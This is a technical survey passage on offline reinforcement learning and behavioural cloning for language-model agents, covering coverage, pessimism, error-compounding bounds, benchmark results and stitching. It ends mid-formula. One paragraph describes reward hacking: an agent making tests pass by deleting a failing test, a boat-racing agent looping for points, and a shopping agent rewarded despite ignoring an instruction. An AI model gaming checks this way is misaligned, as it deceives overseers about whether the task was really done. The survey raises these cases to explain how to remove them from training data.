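# Offline reinforcement learning for language-model agents trained on recorded demonstrations

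## The setting and terms of learning from recorded trajectories

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps. It takes an action, such as searching a web shop, editing a program or answering a customer, then reads the response and acts again. The full record of an attempt, called a trajectory, consists of the instruction, the agent's actions, the observations that followed them, and the outcome. Developers can train an agent on a fixed collection of trajectories in two ways. Behavioural cloning trains the model to reproduce the recorded actions, which for language models is the same as supervised fine-tuning. Offline reinforcement learning also uses how well each attempt turned out, with the aim of training an agent that outperforms whoever produced the recordings. "Offline" means that the agent does not try out actions during training, whereas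 online reinforcement learning improves a model using trajectories it produces as it trains.

The offline setting matters most where trying things out is expensive or risky. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build and a half-trained policy's mistakes affect real people. It is less clear whether learning from the recorded rewards works better than simply copying the recorded behavior. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) noted in *Q-SFT* that the offline RL methods of the time did not reliably beat supervised fine-tuning on dialogue tasks.

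### One trajectory as a decision process

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete trajectory from WebShop, a simulated online shop for training agents. The agent, a small Qwen2.5 model, was instructed to buy a women's hoodie in size large and the colour "vintage camo" for less than 60 dollars, within ten actions. In five steps, it searched, opened the first of the ten products on the results page, clicked the size, clicked the colour, and bought the product. At each step, it wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then one command. The shop returned a reward of 0 after each of the first four steps and 0.8 out of a possible 1 after the purchase.

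Reinforcement learning describes a task like this as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how a state and an action lead to the next state, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For a language model, there are two common ways to define a single action.

The first treats each token, the word piece that a model writes one at a time, as an action. The state is all the text so far. While the agent is writing, the transition is deterministic because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. Once the agent finishes its message, the environment appends a block of text, such as a results page, that the agent could not have known in advance. *SeeUPO* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish answering a single question, where transitions are deterministic, from acting over many turns,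 where they are not.

The second answer takes a whole step as the action. Writing $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the agent's complete message at step $t$, the state is

$$s_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The hoodie purchase is then a chain of five decisions, rather than the few hundred in the token view. The two views describe the same model, since the probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They differ in how much a reward is discounted by the time it reaches the early decisions. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward at the fifth step counts for 81% of its size at the first. Over a thousand tokens, the same discount reduces a reward to practically nothing, which is why Li and colleagues had to fix $\gamma$ at 1 in their token-level runs. In their online experiments, step-level training did somewhat better than token-level training, with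 an average reward of 0.75 against 0.73 in WebShop with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 3.74 against 2.90 in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with a 7-billion-parameter model. This evidence is limited to online training in two small environments.

In both views the state is the entire history, because the agent never sees the true condition of the environment. In the shop, for example, it sees one page rather than the whole catalogue. This makes the task a partially observed decision process, so *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) lets the policy depend on the whole sequence of observations and actions. In the hoodie trajectory, the shop sent back the same page after the agent clicked "large", so the agent could know only from the history that it had already chosen a size. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and some systems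 replace the older part with a summary. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace this practice in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

Using the history as the state makes it harder for offline learning to combine evidence from different trajectories. Jiang and Xie attribute the power of value-based methods to shared states. Many different action sequences pass through the same state, and the records of all of them help to estimate its value. When the state is the history, two agent trajectories share states only until they first differ. Pooling evidence after that point depends on the network giving similar answers for similar histories. Stitching, which combines good parts of different trajectories into behaviour that no single trajectory shows, also depends on this.

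### Policies, rewards and values

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each possible action $a$ in each situation $s$. Here the policy is the language model. The behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ is whoever or whatever produced the recordings, treated as one policy even if many people and programs contributed.

The reward $r_t$ is the number attached to step $t$. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which an agent can receive one reward for completing the task, smaller rewards for progress along the way, and zero at every other step. Many datasets include only the reward for completing the task. The return $G_t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \ldots$. With a single reward at the end and $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language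 models, every step of a trajectory has the same return. All five steps of the hoodie purchase have a return of 0.8, including the careless ones.

Three further quantities say how good a situation or an action is on average:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s;\, \pi], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s, a;\, \pi], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$V$ is the expected return from a situation when the agent follows policy $\pi$. $Q$ is the expected return when the agent takes a particular action first and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, is positive when the action is better than what the policy does on average. A critic is a model trained to estimate such quantities.

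For example, suppose a software agent faces a failing test and can edit the suspicious function right away (A), rerun the test first to read the full error (B), or reinstall the software packages (C). The reward is 1 if the agent eventually fixes the bug and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Share of the recordings | Chance of success afterwards | Contribution to the average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
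| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.45 |

The behaviour policy's success rate is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.55, so $V = 0.55$. An agent that copies the recordings perfectly also succeeds 55% of the time. The best policy always chooses B and succeeds 80% of the time. The most common action, A, has a slightly negative advantage, so a copying agent that always takes its most probable action would succeed only 50% of the time.

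The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}.$$

A perfect copy has a divergence of 0. The policy that always chooses B has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.2$. A policy that puts any probability on an action absent from the recordings has an infinite divergence.

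### What cloning minimises

Training by cloning raises the probability of the recorded tokens. It leaves out the tokens that the agent did not write. Let $y_1, \ldots, y_L$ be the tokens of one trajectory, and let $m_j$ be 1 for a token the agent wrote and 0 for the instruction and the observations. The loss for that trajectory is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{L} m_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j})}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} m_j},$$

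averaged over the dataset. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents to solve physics problems with tools, uses this form. The masked tokens stay in the context, so the model reads a search result before predicting the next command, but it earns nothing for predicting the search result itself. No reward appears anywhere in the formula. In the A/B/C example the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

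Methods weight trajectories and tokens differently. Dividing by each trajectory's own token count, as above, gives a short trajectory as much weight as a long one. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) averages over all action tokens in a training batch, which gives more weight to trajectories with more of them. It applies the copying loss only to tokens that commit the agent to something, such as a tool call; for the reasoning, it only penalises drift from the original model. *EviScene* (2026), on agents that check the factual claims of images, gives tool calls and the final report twice the weight of the reasoning.

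The usual argument for the mask is that the policy does not produce the observations. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that in online training without the mask, unexpected text from the environment causes large spikes in the gradient. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested the convention in *Don't Mask the Environment* by training Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, with and without the mask. After cloning alone, the 4-billion-parameter models had nearly the same single-attempt success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks: 4.5% with the mask and 4.4% without. The 8-billion-parameter model did a little better with the mask, at 9.2% against 7.9%.

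The difference appeared later, when both versions went through the same online reinforcement learning. At 4 billion parameters, the model that had learned to predict observations reached 7.2%, against 5.6% for the other version. At 8 billion, it was behind on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but ahead when it had sixteen tries at each task (27.0% against 23.6%). These gains may not mean that predicting observations teaches the model how the environment works. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that training with rewards for predicting the next observation widened the range of tasks an agent could solve in 64 tries, even when the reward carried no information about the environment. The mask is a sound default for an agent that will only learn offline.

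### What offline reinforcement learning maximises

The objective of offline reinforcement learning is the one that reinforcement learning has always had, the expected return of the policy when it acts for itself:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The difficulty is that the average is over trajectories the new policy would produce, as the subscript $\tau \sim \pi$ indicates, while the learner has only a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of situations, actions, rewards and next situations that $\pi_\beta$ produced. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as answering "what if" questions, because the agent must act differently from the recordings to do better than them, and the learner has to judge those different actions without seeing their results.

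One could try to estimate how well "always B" would do by reweighting, which counts each recorded B as $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ records and ignores the rest. This works for one decision, but over ten in a row, about six trajectories in a million would contain B every time, and each would need a weight of roughly 170,000. Jiang and Xie call this exponential growth the curse of horizon, and it is the main reason for estimating values step by step instead.

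Either way, the data must include the situations and actions that the better policy needs, a requirement called coverage. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measure coverage with a coefficient $C^*$. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of a situation and an action, of how often the pair occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the data. Recordings of a perfect expert have $C^* = 1$. The A/B/C recordings have $C^* = 1/0.3 \approx 3.3$. If nobody had ever tried B, the coefficient would be infinite, and no algorithm could learn from those records that B is the right choice.

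### Why untried actions look good, and pessimism as a remedy

Suppose a critic learns $Q$ from the recordings in the classic way, known as Q-learning. For each recorded step it computes a target from the reward and its own estimate for the next situation,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a'),$$

and then moves its estimate for the recorded action towards that target. The maximum runs over all actions, including those that no record contains. The network produces a number for each of them, but nothing in the data has ever corrected those numbers. Some will be too high and some too low, and the maximum selects the high ones.

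Even modest errors have a strong effect. Suppose ten untried actions would each succeed half of the time, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low. The probability that it overrates at least one of them is 99.9%. That action's estimate is then 0.9, which is higher than B's accurate estimate of 0.8, so the policy switches from an action that works 80% of the time to one that works 50% of the time. The inflated estimate also becomes part of the target for the previous step, so the error moves backwards through the trajectory.

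An online agent would soon try the overrated action, fail half of the time, and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets a record of those failures, so it cannot correct its estimate this way. Levine and colleagues show the result in a 2019 experiment with a simulated running robot. Performance first rose with training and then fell sharply. A larger dataset did not generally prevent the fall, which distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still attributes overestimation to the learned policy querying actions unfamiliar from the data.

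Language models look especially vulnerable to the problem of untried actions, because recordings leave out almost everything a model could write. A vocabulary can hold 128,000 tokens, but a recording shows the outcome of only one at each position. If a whole step is treated as one action, the number of possible messages is practically unlimited.

The general remedy is pessimism, which means assuming that an action is worth less than its estimate when there is little data about it. In the simplest form, the learner subtracts a margin of error from each estimate and picks the action with the highest lower bound. For an action $a$ with $n_a$ records, a standard 95% margin is $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2 n_a)}$. In 100 recordings of the running example, A succeeded 30 times out of 60, B 24 times out of 30 and C once in 10. The lower bounds are 0.34 for A, 0.58 for B and below zero for C, so the learner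 picks B. If the data also included one record of a fourth action, D, that happened to succeed, a learner that compares averages would switch to D, whose average is 1.0. The pessimistic learner would stay with B because D's lower bound is below zero.

When data are scarce, a cautious learner can do no better than one that copies the most common action. Suppose that in ten recordings A succeeded 3 times out of 6 and B 2 times out of 3. The lower bounds are then about 0.00 and −0.04, so the learner chooses A, which is also the most common action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for a single decision of this kind, the shortfall of the lower-bound rule shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ with $N$ recordings, so the learner needs more recordings when the best action is rare in them.

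Nobody can count records per action when each action is a paragraph of text, so methods for large models build in pessimism less directly. One family limits how far the policy may move from the behaviour policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\hat{Q}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon.$$

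Other methods lower the value estimates for actions outside the data or, like implicit Q-learning, never evaluate the critic on such actions. The divergence limit $\epsilon$ involves the same trade-off as the margin of error. Always choosing B requires a divergence of 1.2, and any limit below that forces the agent to keep some probability on A and C. Levine and colleagues warn that if the demonstrators performed poorly, every policy close to theirs may also perform poorly.

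### Where trajectories come from and how they fall short

Coverage depends heavily on who made the recordings. People leave records during their normal work, such as customer service conversations that a company can log. These logs reflect real situations, but they usually show what people did and not what they were thinking, and nobody knows the probabilities with which they chose their actions.

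Developers often train smaller models on recordings of stronger ones. *EviScene* recorded a 397-billion-parameter model using the same interface as the final agent, kept 4,872 reviewed trajectories, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them. The terminal sessions in the masking experiment also came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. These recordings can include the stronger model's reasoning, and developers can produce as many as they are willing to pay for.

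Scripts, programs written by hand for a particular task, produce consistent data with little effort. But a script that always issues the same command in the same situation provides no alternative for comparison, so the rewards give little information about which command is better. Rashidinejad and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which standard offline methods fail on such narrow data, whether it comes from scripts or human demonstrators.

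The fourth source is the agent's own earlier attempts. *TriPhysBench* first trains a model to imitate verified trajectories, then samples new ones from it to obtain better and worse attempts for a second round of training. Because the model generated these attempts, it can already write everything in them, including the failures, and the developers can compute the exact probability of every action.

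Many datasets mix the four. The shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 might come from one demonstrator whose choices varied or from three who each stuck to one choice, and the behaviour policy is the same in both cases.

A trajectory from any source can be flawed in four ways. The most obvious is that it ends in failure. A failed trajectory can still contain good steps. For example, one in five of the recordings in which B was chosen ends in failure, although B was the right choice each time.

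A trajectory can also succeed but waste steps. With an outcome reward and $\gamma = 1$, the wasted steps don't lower the return, so a hoodie bought after three pointless detours still earns 0.8. A discount below 1 makes longer trajectories earn less. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the return from the first step is 0.65 for a purchase in five steps and 0.56 for one in eight. Yang and colleagues note that this use of the discount is largely unexplored for language models.

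It is harder to see when an agent succeeded by luck. The hoodie agent opened the first product listed, saying that it appeared to come in vintage camo, although the results page showed no colours. The product page did offer vintage camo. In another trajectory from Li and colleagues, an agent looking for a women's top in red opened the first result, a men's polo shirt, found only black, gray and light blue, and chose black. The two agents chose in much the same way, but their results differed because of what the shop happened to stock. A learner that considers one trajectory at a time will treat a lucky guess as a good choice, but with enough recordings of similar situations, luck averages out and the estimate of $Q$ approaches the true value.

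Finally, a trajectory can succeed by means that nobody wanted. For example, an agent can make a test suite pass by deleting a failing test. Yang and colleagues describe an older case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. The hoodie trajectory contains a mild instance, since the agent put size and colour in its search terms after being told to leave them out and still received a reward of 0.8. Adding more recordings does not fix this, because every such trajectory is still rewarded as a success. The better an algorithm is at maximising the recorded reward, the more reliably its agent will repeat the unwanted behaviour, unless someone changes the reward or removes those trajectories first.

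## What copying achieves and when rewards allow more

Copying demonstrations is simpler than learning from rewards, since it needs no critic and doesn't require estimating the value of untried actions. Rewards are therefore worth using only if they give the agent something that copying would not. A copy may do worse than its demonstrators because small errors add up over a long task, and even a perfect copy does no better than they did. Since 2010, theorists have shown that the first problem is smaller than it looked. The second is real, but agent recordings only partly meet the conditions under which rewards are known to help.

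### How small errors add up

Suppose a cloned agent picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations its demonstrator meets. Over fifty steps, it could average more than the half a mistake this rate implies, because the rate applies only to situations like those in the recordings. After one mistake, the agent may encounter an error message or a half-edited file that no demonstrator faced, and its error rate there could be far higher.

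Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the classic theorem on this problem, which is due to Ross and Bagnell. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. If each of the $H$ steps costs between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

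$$H^2 \epsilon.$$

One factor of $H$ arises because the agent can leave the expert's path at any of $H$ steps, and the other because leaving it can spoil up to $H$ steps. To keep the average number of spoiled steps below one in a fifty-step task, the error rate would have to be below 0.04%.

No better bound holds in general. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which, by the formula they give, a 1% error rate leads to 9.4 expected mistakes in 50 steps and 28.7 in 100. If the mistakes were independent, the expected numbers would be 0.5 and 1.

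The damage from an error depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most $uH\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches. A mistyped command that returns an error message wastes a step or two, so $u$ is small, but deleting the only copy of a file can make the whole task fail.

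Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get a low error rate in those situations. DAgger runs the clone, asks the expert what to do in each situation the clone reached, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. This requires a live environment and an available expert, which an offline learner does not have. The closest substitute is a dataset in which the demonstrators get into trouble and recover.

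*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the factor $H^2$, even if it can query the expert during training. This seemed to show that copying was poorly suited to long tasks.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found a much better guarantee for the kind of cloning that language-model developers already do, which minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded actions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with $n$ recorded trajectories and probability at least $1-\delta$,

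$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ the clone, $R$ the largest total reward a trajectory can earn, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among. The horizon does not appear. If a task with a single reward at the end becomes ten times as long, the number of trajectories required stays the same under this analysis, whereas it would grow tenfold under the older one.

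The proof compares whole trajectories rather than single steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and the expert would disagree anywhere along a trajectory. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward, and if they do, the clone loses at most $R$. The shortfall is therefore at most $R\rho$. This probability is the same whichever of the two is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The older argument required converting from the situations the expert encounters to those the clone encounters, which introduced a factor of $H$. Minimising the log loss amounts to estimating the distribution of whole trajectories by maximum likelihood. Standard results bound the error of this estimate by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ in squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $\rho$ is at most four times that squared distance.

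The guarantee fits language-model agents well for two reasons. First, it assumes that the policy shares parameters across steps, and a language model uses the same weights at every step. The $H^2$ barrier from 2020 applies to learners that may need a separate policy for each step, so that $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$. Second, the guarantee depends on the total reward $R$, which is at most 1 when the only reward is for success at the end. If every step could earn up to 1, $R$ would equal $H$ and the shortfall would grow in proportion to the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove that in this case no method can guarantee a smaller shortfall in general, even if it can query an expert.

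The assumption that the model can represent the expert is doubtful. A small model may be unable to reproduce the decisions of a much larger one, and a model trained on human customer-service logs may lack facts the employee knew but never typed. Suppose that even the best available clone errs at a rate $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step. For cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions, Foster and colleagues give a shortfall of order $RH(\log|\Pi|/n + \epsilon_{\text{apx}})$, which again grows with the horizon $H$, and more data cannot remove the second term. Log-loss cloning avoids this dependence on the horizon only if the mismatch is small over entire trajectories, which is a stricter requirement.

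Foster and colleagues found both outcomes in their experiments. With a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, lengthening the task did not significantly increase the shortfall. In a small language task, closing a series of brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer strings. Long agent tasks are often harder in the same way, because the agent has more to keep track of.

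Copying experts who vary their choices, as a language model does when it samples its output, takes more data. The leading term of the bound becomes $\sqrt{\sigma^2 \log|\Pi|/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the expected sum of the squared advantages of the expert's actions. Halving this term takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. The term vanishes if the expert only alternates between equally good phrasings, because every advantage is then zero. In the earlier example of an agent with a failing test, the demonstrators mixed good and bad choices, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.04. With one reward at the end, $\sigma^2$ never exceeds $R^2$, so the horizon still does not matter.

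A long task is therefore not in itself a reason to give up on copying. When a clone fails at a long task, the more likely causes are too few recordings, a model too weak to imitate its demonstrators, or demonstrators who were not good enough. Only the last is a direct argument for using rewards, because every bound above is relative to the demonstrator's performance.

### How far plain copying goes today

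In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of cloning for agents, with more than 100 controlled experiments. They trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded trajectories of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, working in a terminal. The tasks came from two sets of software issues and two StackExchange forums, one on everyday computing and one on the cryptocurrency Tezos. The table compares the trained model with the original Qwen3-32B and with Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model with open data, a clone trained on 264,000 examples.

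| Benchmark (% solved) | Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 29.1 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.5 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in six languages) | 28.9 | 24.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL-Parity (calling functions) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 6.8 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
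| GAIA-127 (general assistant tasks) | 9.7 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal (financial research) | 9.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| Average | 22.8 | 40.9 | 44.8 |

Copying alone nearly doubled the average, and scores also rose on five benchmarks that the team did not look at while developing the recipe. In June 2026 this was the best average for any model of up to 32 billion parameters that was built on Qwen3 or an earlier base and trained on open data. Two models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning averaged about 27%, but each was trained on only 4,500 examples, so the methods can't be ranked from these results.

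Raoof and colleagues developed their recipe by varying one part at a time, each time training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 trajectories. The choice of tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources of tasks, scores on a 100-task sample of SWE-Bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%. Using a language model to rewrite the tasks or make them harder did not reliably help at this scale. Choosing tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long responses raised scores by about three percentage points on average compared with choosing tasks at random.

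GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the benchmarks but was the worst teacher. Its clones averaged 11.9% on three of the benchmarks, while clones of GLM-4.7 averaged 18.2%. If clones simply inherited their teacher's ability, GPT-5.3-Codex's clones would have scored higher. The assumption questioned above, that the small model can reproduce its teacher's behaviour, may have held less well for the stronger teacher, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

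Raoof and colleagues also compared three ways to filter the trajectories, none of which uses the outcome. Dropping trajectories with fewer than five turns gave an average of 19.9%, compared with 18.4% for dropping those that ran out of time and 17.1% for dropping those that involved subagents. Longer trajectories contain more text to learn from, so the team repeated the test using 145 million tokens each of long trajectories and randomly selected ones. The long trajectories still did better, at 18.0% versus 14.5%. Perhaps they contain more checks and recoveries, which a clone needs once it has deviated from what the expert would do, but nobody tested this directly.

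More recordings of the same tasks eventually stopped helping. Between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories, the 32-billion-parameter model did not improve by more than the margin of error. When the team first turned the 997 Tezos questions into more than 21,000 variants, the model's score over the same range rose by 7.7 points on the SWE-Bench sample and 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench.

A final experiment added rewards to the training of 8-billion-parameter models. The team first cloned 10,000 trajectories and then used online reinforcement learning on 5,000 short programming tasks. The resulting model averaged 27.9% over the seven benchmarks, about the same as a model cloned from ten times as many trajectories without reinforcement learning (27.4%). The purely cloned model still did better on SWE-Bench Verified, at 38.9% against 31.9%. Reinforcement learning without any cloning first raised the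 average over three benchmarks only from 2.7% to 3.6%. Because the model tried out its own actions during reinforcement learning, the experiment doesn't show how much a model could gain from recorded rewards alone.

### Where rewards provably help

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the guarantees of the two methods directly. They assume a finite list of $|S|$ situations, $N$ recorded steps and a total reward of at most 1. Coverage enters through the coefficient $C^*$ from the previous section, which grows as the best policy's choices become rarer in the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

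$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \;\text{ for copying,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N} \;\text{ for pessimistic offline RL.}$$

More data does not reduce the first term for copying, which reflects the demonstrators' own flaws, but it does shrink both terms for offline reinforcement learning.

With perfect demonstrations, $C^*$ is 1 and rewards bring no benefit in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline learner can then guarantee a loss below about $|S|H/N$, which copying already achieves. All of this loss comes from situations missing from the recordings, where copying and offline reinforcement learning both have to guess. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which an offline cloner gains nothing even when told the expert's advantage for every action in the recorded situations.

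Few datasets are that clean. Demonstrators make mistakes, and the tasks an agent faces after release differ from the recorded ones. Both raise $C^*$. Once $C^*$ exceeds 1 by more than about $1/\sqrt{N}$, copying has the worse guarantee.

Rewards can help even with near-expert data if only a few decisions are critical. Kumar and colleagues call a situation non-critical when many actions are almost as good as the best one, within $\varepsilon/H$ of its value, and the rest are clearly worse. For example, a software agent can read files in almost any order, but a command that overwrites a database has to be right. In non-critical situations, a learner with rewards only needs to rule out the bad actions, whereas copying reproduces the demonstrators' mix of actions, including the occasional bad one. The two methods do equally well on critical decisions. Kumar and colleagues prove that offline reinforcement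 learning does at least as well as copying, up to constants, when at most one step in $H$ is critical. Their proof also requires the data to contain every action in every situation a minimum number of times, which no collection of agent trajectories could literally do.

The largest advantage comes from noisy demonstrators on long tasks, provided that their mistakes widen coverage. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of steps that the best policy spends on a situation and action, and $\mu(s,a)$ the share in the data. The coverage condition asks that for some number $b$ between $\log(H)/N$ and 1,

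$$\mu(s,a) \ge b \quad \text{whenever} \quad d^*(s,a) \ge b/H.$$

Under this condition, the shortfall of offline reinforcement learning is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^*|S|}{N}.$$

Kumar and colleagues summarize this as a shortfall that grows with $\sqrt{H}$, whereas the shortfall from copying grows with $H$. Since they cap the total reward at 1, a bound of $\sqrt{H}$ rules nothing out by itself. For example, with 10,000 trajectories of fifty steps, $N$ is 500,000, and if $b$ is 0.01, the first three terms come to about 0.21. If there are 20,000 possible situations and $C^*$ is 3.3, the last term adds 0.13. The bound for copying, even from perfect demonstrations, multiplies the number of situations by the horizon, so here it is 2, which is useless because it exceeds the maximum reward.

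The condition is demanding because, with these numbers, a decision that comes up once in a hundred trajectories under the best policy has to appear in the data about once every two trajectories. Demonstrators have to deliberately focus on rare but important situations, since random mistakes alone will not produce them that often.

Offline reinforcement learning far outperformed cloning in experiments with simulated robot arms. Kumar and colleagues trained a clone on scripted expert demonstrations. They trained a second agent on an equal amount of data from noisy experts, including failures, using conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. On a task of about 40 steps, the clone succeeded 33% of the time and the second agent 92%. On a task of about 80 steps, the clone succeeded 15% of the time and the second agent 86%. With only the expert data, conservative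 Q-learning reached 52% and 24%, so most of its lead came from the noisy recordings.

Those figures required careful tuning, which the team did without new trials in the environment. With standard settings and expert data, conservative Q-learning scored only 23% and 12% on the two tasks, less than the clone. Even after tuning, it scored 79% against cloning's 86% on one set of human demonstrations, in which a robot hand opens a door. These experiments used small networks in settings where similar positions recur constantly. The suggestion that transfers most easily to language-model agents is to clone first, then record the clone's attempts, including failures, and run offline reinforcement learning on them.

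### Stitching, and why histories get in the way

Part of the advantage on noisy data comes from stitching. For example, in one recording, a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number. The agent searches by email address, finds the order page and offers store credit. The customer leaves, and the reward is 0. In a second recording, a customer gives the order number, the agent opens the order page and issues the refund, and the reward is 1.

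Treat the order page as one shared situation. From there, the recordings show that store credit leads to 0 and a refund to 1. Q-learning passes the better of the two values back to the step before:

$$Q(\text{no number}, \text{search by email}) = 0 + \max(0, 1) = 1.$$

The learned agent searches by email and then issues the refund, a sequence that neither recording contains. An agent cloned from both recordings offers credit half the time, so it succeeds with half the customers who have no order number. An agent cloned from only the successful recording would have no example of such a customer. A method that scores each step by how its own trajectory ended would give the email search a value of 0, although the search was correct.

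One round of improvement on the demonstrators' choices is enough here, but Kumar and colleagues prove that further rounds can help a lot on long tasks when the demonstrators rarely take good actions. On seven Atari games with noisy data, conservative Q-learning clearly outperformed a method that improves on the demonstrators only once.

The example worked because both trajectories passed through the same situation. For a language-model agent, the situation is the full history, so the two order pages count as different situations because they follow different conversations. Once two trajectories separate, they never share a situation again, so the data form a tree.

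In a tree, exact Q-learning loses its advantage. After the last fork, each situation has only one recorded next action, so the maximum is taken over a single value. The update carries the final reward back unchanged, which is the same as scoring each step by how its trajectory ended, so the email search gets a value of 0 again.

Coverage also gets worse. Over ten decisions like the one in the failing-test example, the coverage coefficient for the full history is $(1/0.3)^{10}$, or about 170,000. The number of situations $|S|$ becomes the number of possible histories, and the bounds by Kumar and colleagues no longer guarantee anything.

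Any stitching must therefore come from the network's ability to generalise. After training on a conversation in which a refund succeeded, the critic has to predict that a refund would also succeed in another conversation that led to a similar page. A pretrained language model may be good at this, since it can recognise two descriptions of the same order. But if the customer in the other conversation had mentioned buying the item in a final sale, the refund would not be allowed, and a critic that missed the remark would stitch together a policy that fails. Replacing the history with a short summary would make the two conversations more alike, but might drop that remark. The robot and Atari experiments do not show how well such stitching works for language models, because their learners did not have to match up long histories.

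### What an outcome alone can teach

Many agent datasets contain one number per trajectory, such as whether the tests passed at the end. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) find that how much is lost without rewards for individual steps depends on how the steps combine into the outcome.

If the outcome is the sum of step rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is moderate. Ren and Xie give a pessimistic algorithm that infers the hidden step rewards from the totals, and prove that its shortfall is of order

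$$H^2\sqrt{C/n},$$

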